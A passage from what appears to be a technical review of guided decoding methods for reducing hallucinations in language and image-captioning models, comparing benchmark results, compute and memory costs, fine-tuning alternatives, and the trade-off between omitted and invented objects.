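| Mistral 7B | DESCAPE | 43.4 | 34.8 | 47.9 | 15.7 | 58.8 |
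| Qwen2.5 7B | Beam search | 41.5 | 33.7 | 41.4 | 20.4 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DESCAPE | 42.2 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 21.3 | 57.3 |

The TruthfulQA figure is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The FreshQA figure is the share of correct answers under the benchmark's more lenient marking, and FActScore is the precision of claims in short biographies. The last two columns give F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

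DESCAPE wins nine of the 15 comparisons, mostly by small margins. Llama's gain on TruthfulQA comes entirely from informativeness, which rose from 71.3% to 78.2% while truthfulness fell from 63.6% to 62.0%.

The signal probably explains only a small part of the 22-point gain on biographies. On a sample of 100 prompts, the same search scored 57.8 without the signal, and 61.6 and 61.0 in two runs with it. On TruthfulQA, the score rose from 43.6 to 52.8 in one run but only to 48.2 in another, half the gain. Most of the gain came from the penalty, since the score reached 51.6 without the bonus.

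The true δ did slightly worse than the probe's estimate of it on TruthfulQA with all three generators, and with Mistral it lowered truthfulness from 66.3% under greedy decoding to 60.2%. If the signal itself produced the gains, the true δ should have worked at least as well as the estimate. A penalty threshold of 3 also seems low for an abnormal spike. With Llama, the probe's median positive prediction was 3.1, so more than half of its positive predictions fell in the penalised range.

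Ryu and colleagues also tried limits based on the probe's predictions, which gave a bonus to Llama's tokens scoring between 3.1 and 7.4 and penalised only those scoring higher. Many tokens penalised under the main settings would get a bonus under these limits, yet the TruthfulQA score fell by only 0.5 points. Rescoring may still help, but these results give little evidence that it does so by detecting false facts.

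### Asking the generator to check its own phrases

For image captions, a program can show the generator the photograph again and ask whether a phrase matches it. In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) use this check to train a scorer without human labels. They call the method Phase-wise Self-Reward Decoding (PSRD).

A phase is a phrase that usually ends at a comma, full stop or conjunction. In captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for 500 photographs, false words were most common at the start of each phase, so PSRD intervenes there.

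To collect enough errors for training, Zhang and colleagues added noise to some photographs and used some prompts that invited speculation. The generator then judged each phrase against the clean photograph, and the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" became the training signal. The data contained about 400,000 phrases judged accurate and 40,000 judged false.

The scorer is a version of CLIP trained on these judgements. For each photograph, training raises the similarity score of an accurate phrase above that of a false one, with a target gap of 0.3. Pairs get more weight when the generator was confident about both phrases. Another loss term trains the scorer to give false phrases about the same photograph similar representations.

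During decoding, the generator writes five versions of each phrase, each starting with one of its five most probable first tokens, and the program accepts a version if its score passes a threshold. If none passes, the program adds contrastive decoding, which also runs the generator on a distorted copy of the photograph and penalises words that remain probable there. The program strengthens this penalty up to a limit and, if every attempt fails, uses the original version with the best score.

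On AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, PSRD halved the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image. The other rows show the results after Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the method. All figures are percentages.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B with | False objects | Captions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 7.8 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| Full PSRD | 3.9 | 20.1 | 48.2 |
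| Ordinary CLIP as the scorer | 8.7 | 24.4 | 41.7 |
| One starting token per phrase | 8.3 | not reported | 52.0 |
| Three starting tokens per phrase | 6.7 | not reported | 47.1 |
| Intervention later in the phrase | 6.1 | 33.6 | 47.5 |
| No contrastive decoding | 3.5 | 14.7 | 41.7 |

This is better evidence for a learned signal than DESCAPE's ablations, where the share of false objects fell only when the trained scorer was combined with extra candidates. Extra candidates scored by ordinary CLIP didn't lower it, and neither did the trained scorer with only one starting token.

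The comparison with ordinary CLIP may be unfair, because the acceptance threshold appears to be a similarity of 0.30, while the average CLIP score in ViMaR's training data was only 0.21. If Zhang and colleagues kept the same threshold for ordinary CLIP, most phrases would have failed and triggered contrastive decoding. A separate classification test on MHal-detect, a set of labelled captions, avoids this problem. The trained scorer classified 72.0% of examples correctly, a modest improvement over the 68.9% achieved by the CLIP model it started from.

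PSRD also lowered the share of false objects for three other generators. With LLaVA-Next-7B, the share fell from 7.1% to 4.7%, but coverage dropped from 55.8% to 45.3%. Zhang and colleagues call this drop slight, but the captions mentioned almost a fifth fewer of the objects present. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, coverage rose from 49.4% to 52.0%.

External scorers trained on annotated data may keep more detail. In the published comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using Mañas and colleagues' reward models gave 4.4% false objects and 62.5% coverage.

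### Checking whether a word fits the text so far

Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, take their signal from hidden states without training a probe. Their method, also called Token-Guard, scores each candidate token by a fixed formula:

score = 0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × probability

Similarity compares the token's hidden state with the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far, and the probability is the one the generator assigns to the token. Candidates that score below 0.4 fail.

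Neither part of the formula measures truth. If "1912" and "1915" fit a sentence about a bridge equally well, with similarities of 0.6, and the generator gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, their scores are 0.64 and 0.44. The token the generator already preferred scores higher, whether or not the date is right. The paper offers a proof that token checking reduces expected hallucination, but the proof assumes that the score measures how likely a token is to be wrong, and that assumption is in doubt.

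In the next stage, the program groups accepted tokens into segments and scores each segment by its token scores, the smoothness of its hidden states and its similarity to the input. It keeps segments that score above 0.75, discards those below 0.55, and rewrites the weakest token and its neighbours in the rest. In the last stage, it assembles the segments into complete answers and checks them for consistency and agreement with relevant knowledge sources. If an answer still fails after two rounds, the program outputs "cannot answer".

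Zhu and colleagues tested the method on seven question sets, and the reported improvement is large. These are average F1 scores:

| Decoding | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 44.3 |
| Chain of thought | 34.6 | 45.1 |
| Guided decoding with self-evaluation | 34.7 | 45.8 |
| Token-Guard | 51.0 | 54.0 |

The guided-decoding baseline is a beam search in which the generator evaluates its own reasoning steps.

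However, F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer, not how often the model hallucinates. If the reference answer is "61", the answer "61 yards" scores only 67, and a correct full-sentence explanation scores much lower. Token-Guard's prompts specify the answer format for each question set, such as starting with "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" for medical questions, so they can raise F1 without making any answer more accurate.

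In an ablation on two of the question sets, full Token-Guard averaged 56.2. Its score fell to 43.9 without the special prompts and to 37.3 without token scoring. The self-evaluation baseline averaged 39.1 on the same two sets, so removing the prompts cuts Token-Guard's lead from about 17 points to about 5.

Removing token scoring lowers Token-Guard's performance, but it also disrupts the later stages, which use the token scores, so the drop doesn't show that the scores detect falsehoods. Zhu and colleagues also report that Token-Guard beat selection by probability alone on four question sets, which suggests that the rest of the system helps. To test the similarity signal itself, researchers would need to keep the prompts, candidates and repair steps fixed and change only the score.

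The settings may also fit the test questions too closely. In the paper's search over settings, the chosen ones scored an F1 of 51.03, identical to the headline result, which suggests that the search and the final test used the same questions. Zhu and colleagues didn't pick the highest-scoring settings, which reached 57.34 but took almost twice as long, so overfitting probably isn't the main source of the improvement.

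### Using disagreement with a smaller model

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation from a large model, which normally has to run once for every new token. A small *draft model* writes several tokens ahead, and the large *target model* checks them all in a single pass. If the draft model gives a token probability q and the target model gives it p, the program accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose p is greater than q, then drafting resumes.

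For example, suppose the draft gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the target gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. The program accepts A four times out of five, so A appears with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. It always accepts B and replaces each rejected A with B, so B appears with probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. These probabilities match the target model's exactly, so ordinary speculative decoding neither adds nor removes hallucinations.

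*SFAD* (Speculative Factuality-Aware Decoding; Chen, Wang and Hu, 2026) trains the draft model to follow a supplied document. It then treats a confident disagreement between the draft and target models as a sign that the target may be ignoring the document. Both are Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion parameters in the draft and 14 billion in the target.

This signal comes only partly from the target model, because Chen and colleagues trained the draft model on about 36,000 pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers. For half of the pairs, they made the unfaithful answer by swapping names, changing numbers or reversing relations, and they used GPT-4o to correct original answers that were wrong.

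They call the signal epistemic friction:

friction = D × (1 − H / ln |V|)^γ

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' token probabilities. It ranges from 0 when the probabilities are identical to about 0.69 when the models give probability to entirely different tokens. The second factor measures the draft's certainty, where H is the entropy of the draft's probabilities, |V| is the vocabulary size, and γ is at least 1.

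The certainty factor is less strict than its name suggests. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens and γ = 1, a draft evenly split between two tokens still has a certainty of 0.94. Only a much larger γ would stop such a draft from influencing the target.

When friction is below a threshold, the usual accept-or-reject check applies. Above it, the program raises the target's raw scores for tokens that are plausible under the draft model and that the draft scores higher than the target does. At full strength, each of these tokens gets the draft's raw score. Raw scores have no fixed zero point, so comparing them makes sense only if the two models happen to use similar scales.

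| | HotpotQA, exact match | XSum, faithfulness | CLAPNQ, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B alone | 41.8 | 72.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B with AdaCAD | 45.6 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-14B with SFAD | 52.2 | 87.4 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 56.1 | 87.5 | 92.5 |

HotpotQA contains factual questions, XSum contains news articles to summarise, and CLAPNQ contains questions that need longer answers based on a passage. AdaCAD is a contrastive method that compares the target's predictions with and without the document. SFAD beats it slightly on XSum and by a wide margin on CLAPNQ. These results reflect both the draft's extra training and the disagreement rule, so they don't show how much the rule contributes.

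Chen and colleagues compared differently trained versions of the draft model on 200 examples where a document conflicted with what the model had learned earlier. The version trained only to imitate faithful answers still relied heavily on what it had learned earlier, while versions trained on preferences between faithful and unfaithful answers relied on it much less.

SFAD also takes only 78% to 85% as long as the target alone. This speed-up of 1.2 to 1.3 times is well below the 2.48 times claimed in the abstract.

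### When the generator is confidently wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a generator can't easily expose a mistake that it confidently believes. The same false belief may affect both the text and the signal:

| Method | Possible effect of a confident false belief |
|---|---|
| DESCAPE | Recalling the false fact produces no unusual spike |
| PSRD | The generator approves the false phrase, and the scorer learns to do the same |
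| Token-Guard | The false token gets a high score because it is probable |
| SFAD | The draft shares the belief, so the two models agree |

The objection applies most directly to Token-Guard, whose score includes the generator's probability. It applies less to SFAD when a document contradicts the false belief, since the draft has learned to follow documents. If the document doesn't address the point, two models from the same family could easily make the same mistake.

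PSRD's advantage is that the generator can check a phrase against the photograph, but the check also misses errors. Zhang and colleagues compared 3,407 of LLaVA's judgements with AMBER's evaluation tool and found 87.4% correct. Their precision and recall figures imply that LLaVA approved either 11% or 16% of the false phrases, depending on which class they counted as positive. Giving more weight to confident judgements helps on average, since removing the weights raised the share of false objects from 3.9% to 4.7%, but it doesn't solve the problem because confident mistakes then count more than hesitant ones.

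Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that DESCAPE doesn't distinguish between a generator that lacks a fact and one that has the fact but fails to use it. Their analysis mainly concerns the second case, and they chose the layers using only questions that the generator could answer. The spikes on false tokens might still reveal some confident errors, but Ryu and colleagues didn't sort those tokens by the generator's confidence.

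Zhang and colleagues came closest to a direct test by using prompts designed to produce confident hallucinations. PSRD reduced the share of false objects from 9.0% to 5.0%, and the share of captions with a hallucination from 42.5% to 22.0%. These reductions are similar to the ones with ordinary prompts, which is encouraging. But these prompts can also produce hesitant errors, and the averages don't show which kind PSRD removed. A cleaner experiment would group the generator's false statements by the probability it gave them, then measure how many in each group the guidance prevented.

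## What guided decoding costs

For each answer, guided decoding generates text that it then discards, and it runs the scorer on every candidate. The scorer also takes up memory on the graphics processor (GPU) and has to be trained beforehand.

### Counting tokens and scorer passes

A forward pass is one run of a model over its input. Without guidance, the generator makes one pass per token. Choi and colleagues count the extra passes for three token-level methods. NADO needs one scorer pass per token, because its scorer outputs a value for every possible next token at once. FUDGE's scorer rates one candidate at a time, so k candidate tokens take k passes. KCTS runs N simulations before each token, and each simulation takes one pass of the generator and one of the scorer.

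Sentence search with K candidates generates K times as much text and needs K scores per sentence. With six candidates per sentence, a caption of five 20-token sentences takes 600 generated tokens instead of 100, plus 30 scorer passes. The table compares the methods for a text of T tokens and S sentences. Its last two columns apply the formulas to this caption, with 50 candidate tokens for FUDGE and 50 simulations for KCTS.

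| Method | Generated tokens | Scorer passes | Tokens, example | Scorer passes, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | T | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| NADO | T | T | 100 | 100 |
| FUDGE | T | k × T | 100 | 5,000 |
| KCTS | N × T | N × T | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Best-of-30 | 30 × T | 30 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Sentence search, 6 candidates | K × T | K × S | 600 | 30 |

A pass takes more computation when the scorer is larger or the input is longer, because a model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it processes. LLaVA-1.5 turns a photograph into 576 tokens, and a scorer built the same way would have to process them along with each 20-token sentence. Scoring 30 sentences would therefore mean processing almost 18,000 tokens, about 30 times as many as the generator produced. Processing the photograph once and reusing the result reduces the total to 1,176. CLIP avoids reprocessing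 the image for each sentence because it encodes the two separately.

KCTS needs much less compute if it guides only the start of a reply. Guiding all 32 tokens takes 3,200 passes, counting both models. Guiding the first five tokens and sampling the rest takes 527, about a sixth as many. This setting kept 63% of the improvement in groundedness.

### Why the wait grows more slowly than the token count

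Generating 600 tokens can take less than six times as long as generating 100. To produce one token, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 14 gigabytes. The 80-gigabyte A100, a common data-centre GPU, reads about 2,000 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least 7 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token would take less than 0.05 milliseconds at the chip's top speed, so the GPU spends nearly all its time reading from memory.

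The GPU can read the weights once per step and add a token to all six candidates, so the example caption still takes 100 steps, with five pauses for scoring. By this estimate, the GPU could process about 150 texts per reading before the arithmetic took as long as the memory access. The real limit is lower, because the GPU must also read stored intermediate results for each text.

On a busy server, other people's requests already fill the batch space that extra candidates would use. A server with room for 150 texts at once can serve 150 people with greedy decoding, 25 people with six candidates each, or five people with 30 each. For someone running a model on their own GPU, guided decoding mostly means a longer wait, while a company with many users pays for nearly every extra token.

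### Measured times for sentence search

Mañas and colleagues report the clearest timings. They ran greedy decoding and their own method, multimodal reward-guided decoding (MRGD), on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the same software and one A100.

| Decoding | Seconds per caption | Compared with greedy | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.35 | 1 | 15.05% |
| MRGD, 10 candidates | 6.79 | 5.0 | 5.76% |
| MRGD, 30 candidates | 14.78 | 10.9 | 4.53% |

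Decoding with thirty candidates per sentence took about 11 times as long as greedy decoding, much more than the memory argument alone would predict. Scoring takes time, and because the candidates differ in length, the program probably has to wait for the longest one before choosing.

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten candidates. They lower CHAIRi by 9.3 percentage points for 5.4 extra seconds, or 1.7 points per second. The next 20 candidates lower it by 1.2 points for another 8 seconds, or 0.15 points per second. Ten candidates therefore seem better than 30 for most purposes.

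The error rates match those of the MRGD version that uses only the hallucination scorer, so the times probably exclude MRGD's second scorer, which rewards coverage and needs an object detector. Mañas and colleagues also timed beam search with 30 beams at 15.14 seconds, almost the same as MRGD, but beam search ran in different software, so the two times aren't directly comparable.

MRGD with five candidates per sentence had a lower CHAIRi than best-of-30 with the same scorer, so it is at least six times as efficient in terms of the number of candidates. The speedup is likely to be smaller, because best-of-30 can generate all its captions in one batch without stopping after each sentence. On a busy server, where every token uses capacity, the speedup should be closer to sixfold.

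### What VisVM and ViMaR held equal

Wang and colleagues measured the GPU-hours needed to generate 1,000 captions on eight A100s. Search guided by VisVM or CLIP added the fewest GPU-hours over greedy decoding. Best-of-30 used significantly more than VisVM, and tree search used about seven times as many.

VisVM and tree search used the same candidate settings at each step, but tree search required more computation because it ran for ten iterations. Their hallucination rates were almost equal, so the comparison shows that a trained value model can replace a lot of searching. However, the comparison doesn't count training the value model, a step that tree search with CLIP doesn't need.

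VisVM's advantage over CLIP is less clear. Wang and colleagues call VisVM nearly twice as computationally efficient because it performed as well with 8 candidates as CLIP did with 16. But VisVM has 7 billion parameters, far more than CLIP. In timings by Deria and colleagues, VisVM-guided search took 1.6 times as long as CLIP-guided search. If that ratio applies here and time is proportional to the number of candidates, halving the candidates would save only about a fifth of the time.

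The same timings are the basis for the claim that ViMaR, which repairs a complete caption, is over four times as fast as VisVM:

| Decoding | Seconds per caption | Compared with greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 62 | 1 |
| ViMaR | 108 | 1.7 |
| CLIP-guided | 286 | 4.6 |
| VisVM-guided | 462 | 7.5 |
| Best-of-30 | 668 | 10.8 |

It's hard to tell which settings these methods shared. Deria and colleagues write that they kept the number of decoding calls identical, but later say that ViMaR had a smaller budget than VisVM. By their description, VisVM chose among 30 candidates for each sentence, five times as many as in Wang and colleagues' own tests. If it used six candidates and its time were proportional to their number, VisVM would take about 92 seconds, less than ViMaR. Batching would make the real saving smaller, but ViMaR's fourfold speed advantage could easily disappear.

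The figure for best-of-30 is even stranger. ViMaR also starts by writing 30 complete captions and then does more work on the best one, yet it finishes 560 seconds sooner. The main extra step in best-of-30 is having GPT-4o pick the best caption, which seems unlikely to have taken more than nine minutes per photograph. More likely, the two methods batched their captions differently.

Greedy decoding took 62 seconds here, 46 times as long as in the MRGD test. LLaVA-Next, the generator in this test, tends to write longer captions than LLaVA-1.5, but not 46 times longer. The setup was probably slow for another reason, so the ratios may not hold on a faster one.

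ViMaR may still be faster than VisVM when both use the same number of candidates. It scores each of its 30 captions once. With 30 candidates per sentence, VisVM would need 270 scores for a nine-sentence caption and would have to pause generation nine times to compute them. A fair test would give both methods the same number of candidates and the same batching.

### The overhead of self-signal methods

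Methods that build a scorer from the generator's own signals are usually said to have lower overhead. Their published figures use different baselines, so the table lists the baseline for each.

| Method | Baseline | Reported time | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRGD, 10 candidates | Greedy decoding | 5.0 times per caption | Needs an external scorer |
| ViMaR | Greedy decoding | 1.7 times per caption | Unclear batching |
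| DESCAPE | Greedy decoding | 1.10 times per token | Depends on early stopping |
| PSRD | M3ID | 4.0 times per question | M3ID has its own overhead |
| SFAD | Target model alone | 0.78 to 0.85 times | Needs a specially trained draft model |

Ryu and colleagues measured 27.5 milliseconds per token for DESCAPE, compared with 25.0 for greedy decoding and 38.5 for ordinary beam search. The DESCAPE figure looks too low. The method is a form of beam search that keeps five texts going and also runs a probe on the candidates, so it shouldn't be faster than ordinary beam search.

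The explanation appears to be early stopping, which ends the search once a finished text outscores all the unfinished ones. On 100 TruthfulQA questions, switching it off raised the time per token from 27.5 to 56.1 milliseconds, with almost no change in the score. The same rule might also have made ordinary beam search faster. Time per token also doesn't account for the length of the answers, and Ryu and colleagues note that DESCAPE tends to produce longer ones.

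The paper also reports a throughput of 36.3 tokens per second, but this figure is just one second divided by 27.5 milliseconds per token. It doesn't measure throughput on a server with many users, where five texts still take up five places.

The probe does save time compared with calculating DESCAPE's signal directly, which took 53.6 milliseconds per token.

PSRD's running time depends on its acceptance threshold. At the strictest setting, Zhang and colleagues report that it takes four times as long as M3ID, another method that corrects the generator during decoding. The slowdown compared with greedy decoding is probably larger, since PSRD writes at least five versions of every phrase. Lowering the threshold makes PSRD faster because more phrases pass, but it also lets more hallucinations through.

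SFAD is the only method in the table that is faster than its unguided baseline, because it builds on speculative decoding. Comparing it with ordinary speculative decoding would show how much time the guidance itself adds.

### Memory and training

Scorers vary widely in size. VisVM is as large as its 7-billion-parameter generator, and together they need 28 gigabytes of memory, which would not fit on a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card. MRGD's hallucination scorer starts from PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, and needs about 6 gigabytes.

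KCTS and DESCAPE need far less memory. KCTS reuses the generator's weights and adds 0.21% more, about 13 megabytes for a 3-billion-parameter model. But the added weights change the model's internal calculations, so the scorer still needs its own forward passes. DESCAPE's probe for Llama 3.1 8B has around 2 million parameters and uses hidden states that the generator has already computed, so it needs little extra computation or memory.

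Candidates also take up memory. LLaVA-1.5-7B stores about half a megabyte of intermediate results per token, so 30 complete captions of 100 tokens need about 1.5 gigabytes. Searching sentence by sentence needs only about 0.3 gigabytes for 30 versions of a 20-token sentence, because it can delete the rejected versions before starting the next sentence.

The compute used for training differs even more. Wang and colleagues trained VisVM on eight A100s for 50 hours, or 400 GPU-hours. Training made three passes over 378,000 examples and updated all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. Mañas and colleagues trained MRGD's hallucination scorer in about nine minutes on eight H100s, a newer and faster GPU, which comes to 1.2 GPU-hours. They made one pass over about 30,600 examples and updated only a small set of added weights.

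MRGD's training data came from existing preference datasets, which saved time, although building those datasets had already taken resources. VisVM needed no human labels, but the generator first had to write about 46,000 captions. The training times show that a useful caption scorer can take very little compute to train if suitable preference data already exists. Because the two scorers are not equivalent, the difference in training time doesn't mean that 400 GPU-hours were wasted.

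### Fine-tuning on captions that search selects

Developers can search once to create training data instead of searching for every new photograph. Wang and colleagues used VisVM to write captions for 9,215 photographs, then fine-tuned the generator on them three times over. They repeated this with captions from greedy decoding, best-of-30 and CLIP-guided search. Deria and colleagues did the same with ViMaR and 23,240 photographs.

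Each pair of columns gives the CHAIRs of the decoding method itself and of a generator fine-tuned on its captions:

| Source of captions | LLaVA-Next-7B, decoding | LLaVA-Next-7B, fine-tuned | Qwen2-VL-7B, decoding | Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 32.4% | 33.2% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Best-of-30 | 27.1% | 30.0% | not tested | 25.4% |
| CLIP-guided | 28.4% | 26.0% | 27.3% | 23.6% |
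| VisVM-guided | 26.2% | 22.6% | 24.5% | 21.4% |
| ViMaR | 23.1% | 20.8% | not tested | not tested |

Fine-tuning on VisVM's captions gave a lower hallucination rate than VisVM's search with both generators. Extra training alone doesn't explain this, since fine-tuning on greedy captions changed the rate by only about one point.

The comparison matters most if the fine-tuned model no longer needs to search. Wang and colleagues don't specify the decoding method for this test, but the untuned model's scores are identical to its greedy scores elsewhere in the paper, so the tuned models probably used greedy decoding too.

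A model fine-tuned on the outputs of a search can outperform the search itself. One possible reason is that search has to choose among partly random candidates, while fine-tuning on thousands of good choices changes which outputs the generator is likely to produce. A less welcome possibility is that the tuned models mention fewer objects. The fine-tuning results don't include coverage or caption length, so it's impossible to tell.

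The benefit is also less consistent outside COCO captions, which the training data resembled. On MMHal, LLaVA-Next-7B hallucinated in 52% of answers before fine-tuning, 44% afterward, and 39% with VisVM's search. ViMaR shows the same pattern, with 38% after fine-tuning and 35% with search. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the rates were almost equal, at 28% and 29%.

Fine-tuning on VisVM's captions didn't appear to damage the models' other abilities. It improved scores on seven tests of visual comprehension by an average of 5.5% for LLaVA-Next and 1.8% for Qwen2-VL. This matters because developers often choose guided decoding to avoid such damage.

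#### When training pays for itself

Fine-tuning becomes cheaper than search once

number of captions > one-off cost ÷ cost saved per caption

The MRGD timings allow a rough estimate for VisVM. If search takes 6.8 seconds per caption and greedy decoding takes 1.35, replacing search with greedy decoding after fine-tuning saves about 5.4 seconds per caption. Generating the 9,215 training captions by search would take 17 GPU-hours, and three rounds of fine-tuning on them would take about another 10 at the speed of VisVM's own training. The time saved would match this total of 27 GPU-hours after about 18,000 captions, or after about 44,000 if fine-tuning were five times as slow.

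These numbers leave out the 400 GPU-hours for VisVM itself, because both options need it. They also combine measurements from different models, so only their order of magnitude is meaningful. Still, a service that writes thousands of captions a day would recover the upfront compute within weeks.

Search makes more sense for someone with a few hundred photographs, or someone who can't change the generator's weights. It also suits developers who replace their generator often, provided that the scorer works with the new one, as MRGD's scorer did with two other generators. Users can also change the search settings for each request. Mañas and colleagues contrast a visually impaired person using a smartphone, who needs a reliable description quickly, with someone writing captions to train another model, who can wait longer.

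Fine-tuning can also work without search. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with RLAIF-V, which uses preferences from open models, had 2.9% false objects and 50.2% coverage on AMBER. PSRD was worse on both measures, at 3.9% and 48.2%, and the trained model needed no extra computation per answer. On Object HalBench, PSRD did slightly better than RLAIF-V.

MRGD also did better than the fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5 in Mañas and colleagues' comparison. The closest was POVID, another preference-trained version, with a CHAIRi of 5.4% against MRGD's 4.5%. But many of those figures come from earlier papers with their own test conditions. Wang and colleagues report a CHAIRi of 9.4% for POVID, so whether training or search does better can depend on whose measurements one uses.

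### Spending the computation on another generator

A developer could also use the extra computation for a larger model. Choi and colleagues' results come closest to an equal-compute test, although they didn't present them as one. NADO runs two 3-billion-parameter models for each token, which takes a little over half as much arithmetic as one run of the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XXL.

| | Parameters used per token | Dialogue, UniEval | Summaries, UniEval |
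|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, unguided | 3 billion | 75.7 | 86.0 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, unguided | 11 billion | 75.5 | 88.6 |
| Flan-T5-XL with NADO | 6 billion | 81.1 | 93.7 |

Guided decoding performs better here with less computation, and using the larger model barely helps. However, random sampling may have lowered the performance of both unguided models. Running the larger one with greedy decoding would settle that.

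Using a larger model also reduced false objects in captions only modestly. Moving from the 7-billion to the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 roughly doubled the computation per token and lowered the rate of false objects on AMBER from 7.8% to 6.7%. PSRD lowered it to 3.9% with the smaller model, but required more computation than doubling the model's size.

Model size may matter so little in these tasks because the generator has a document or photograph to work from. Chakrabarti's results for the Qwen3 family suggest that additional parameters help more when a model has to answer from memory. None of the comparisons with larger models fixed the amount of computation in advance and then tested which use of it produced fewer false statements.

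A newer model may be a better choice than a larger one. SmolVLM-2 has 2.2 billion parameters, less than a third as many as LLaVA-1.5-7B. With plain greedy decoding, Mañas and colleagues measured its CHAIRi on COCO at 6.06%, close to the 5.76% that LLaVA-1.5 reached with ten candidates per sentence. SmolVLM-2 covered fewer objects than LLaVA-1.5 did under greedy decoding, 70.2% against 81.3%, so its lower CHAIRi may come partly from mentioning fewer objects. Changing the prompt requires even fewer resources. Asking LLaVA-1.5 for the desired kind of caption lowered its CHAIRi from 15.05% to 13.50%, but the same approach slightly raised CHAIRi for the newer, 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision.

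MRGD can also improve these newer models, but there is less left to improve. With 30 candidates and the hallucination scorer, CHAIRi fell by 10.5 points for LLaVA-1.5, by 1.7 for SmolVLM-2 and by 1.4 for Llama 3.2 Vision. In each case, the search generates about 30 times as much text as decoding without it.

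## What guided outputs leave out or copy

A lower rate of false statements is only worth the extra computation if the answers are still useful. Suppose someone asks who designed a bridge and when it opened, and the generator has a document with the sentence "The bridge, designed by Ana Ruiz, opened in 1915 after six years of work." A scorer that only penalises unsupported statements would accept "The bridge opened in 1915", which leaves out the designer, or "The work took six years", which is true but doesn't answer the question. It would also accept the whole sentence copied word for word, which answers the question but is something a search engine could have returned.

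The evidence on omission comes mostly from image captions, and the evidence on copying comes mostly from dialogue. The best evidence on irrelevant answers is about training generators rather than guiding them.

### A second scorer for missing objects

MRGD, the sentence-by-sentence search that Mañas and colleagues built for captions, addresses omission by using one scorer for hallucination and another for coverage. The user decides how much each one counts.

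The hallucination scorer learns from pairs of responses to the same image, a preferred one (y⁺) and one with more hallucination (y⁻). Its training loss is

L = −ln σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) + (r(y⁺) − 1)² + r(y⁻)²

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which only fixes the difference between two scores. The other two pull the preferred response's score towards 1 and the other one's towards 0, so that the score has a similar scale to coverage, which is a share.

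The coverage scorer needs no training of its own. An object detector lists the objects in the photograph, a grammar tool picks out the objects in the caption, and a word-similarity model decides which of them match:

r_rec = objects in the caption that match a detected object ÷ objects detected

This formula subtracts nothing when a caption mentions objects that aren't in the photograph. It also counts matching words in the caption rather than matched objects in the photograph so, taken literally, it could give a caption that mentions "a frisbee" and "a disc" credit twice for one frisbee.

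The search keeps the candidate with the highest weighted sum, w × r_hal + (1 − w) × r_rec. Mañas and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of boats on the water:

| Candidate opening | r_hal | r_rec | Sum at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of water filled with boats | 1.14 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| A "bay golf course" with boats at the docks | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| A green park beside two lakes | −0.17 | 0.03 | −0.07 |

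The hallucination scores differ by up to 1.31 and the coverage scores by only 0.07, so equal weights don't give the scorers equal influence. In this example, the hallucination scorer still dominates at w = 0.25.

#### Trading errors against omissions

These results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B with 30 candidates per sentence, which took about 11 times as long as greedy decoding. All figures are percentages.

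| Decoding | AMBER: false objects | AMBER: captions with a hallucination | AMBER: coverage | COCO: CHAIRi | COCO: CHAIRs | COCO: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 7.6 | 31.8 | 49.3 | 15.05 | 48.94 | 81.30 |
| MRGD, w = 1 | 3.4 | 15.9 | 52.4 | 4.53 | 18.19 | 76.04 |
| MRGD, w = 0.75 | 3.2 | 17.3 | 56.7 | 4.76 | 19.28 | 76.84 |
| MRGD, w = 0.5 | 4.4 | 25.4 | 60.8 | 5.34 | 22.54 | 78.63 |
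| MRGD, w = 0.25 | 6.5 | 37.7 | 63.8 | 7.67 | 32.63 | 81.56 |
| MRGD, w = 0 | 14.8 | 65.0 | 64.3 | 24.20 | 73.42 | 85.23 |

On COCO, using the hallucination scorer alone (w = 1) causes omissions, but they explain only a small part of the improvement. If we ignore repeated mentions, the number of false objects for every 100 real ones in the photographs is roughly coverage × CHAIRi ÷ (1 − CHAIRi). Greedy captions name about 81 of the 100 real objects and add 14 false ones. Captions guided by the hallucination scorer name 76 and add fewer than 4. These captions are also slightly longer than the greedy ones, so the search wasn't simply stopping early.

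At w = 0.25, the omissions disappear. CHAIRi is about half the greedy figure, and coverage is marginally higher.

On AMBER, the hallucination scorer raised coverage even without the other scorer. At w = 0.25, however, the share of false objects falls from 7.6% to 6.5%, while the share of captions with any hallucination rises from 31.8% to 37.7%. Both can happen because, by the same rough calculation, these captions name 28% more objects than the greedy captions and about 9% more false ones. A reader who wants captions without any errors would be worse off, but someone who wants a fuller description might accept the extra errors.

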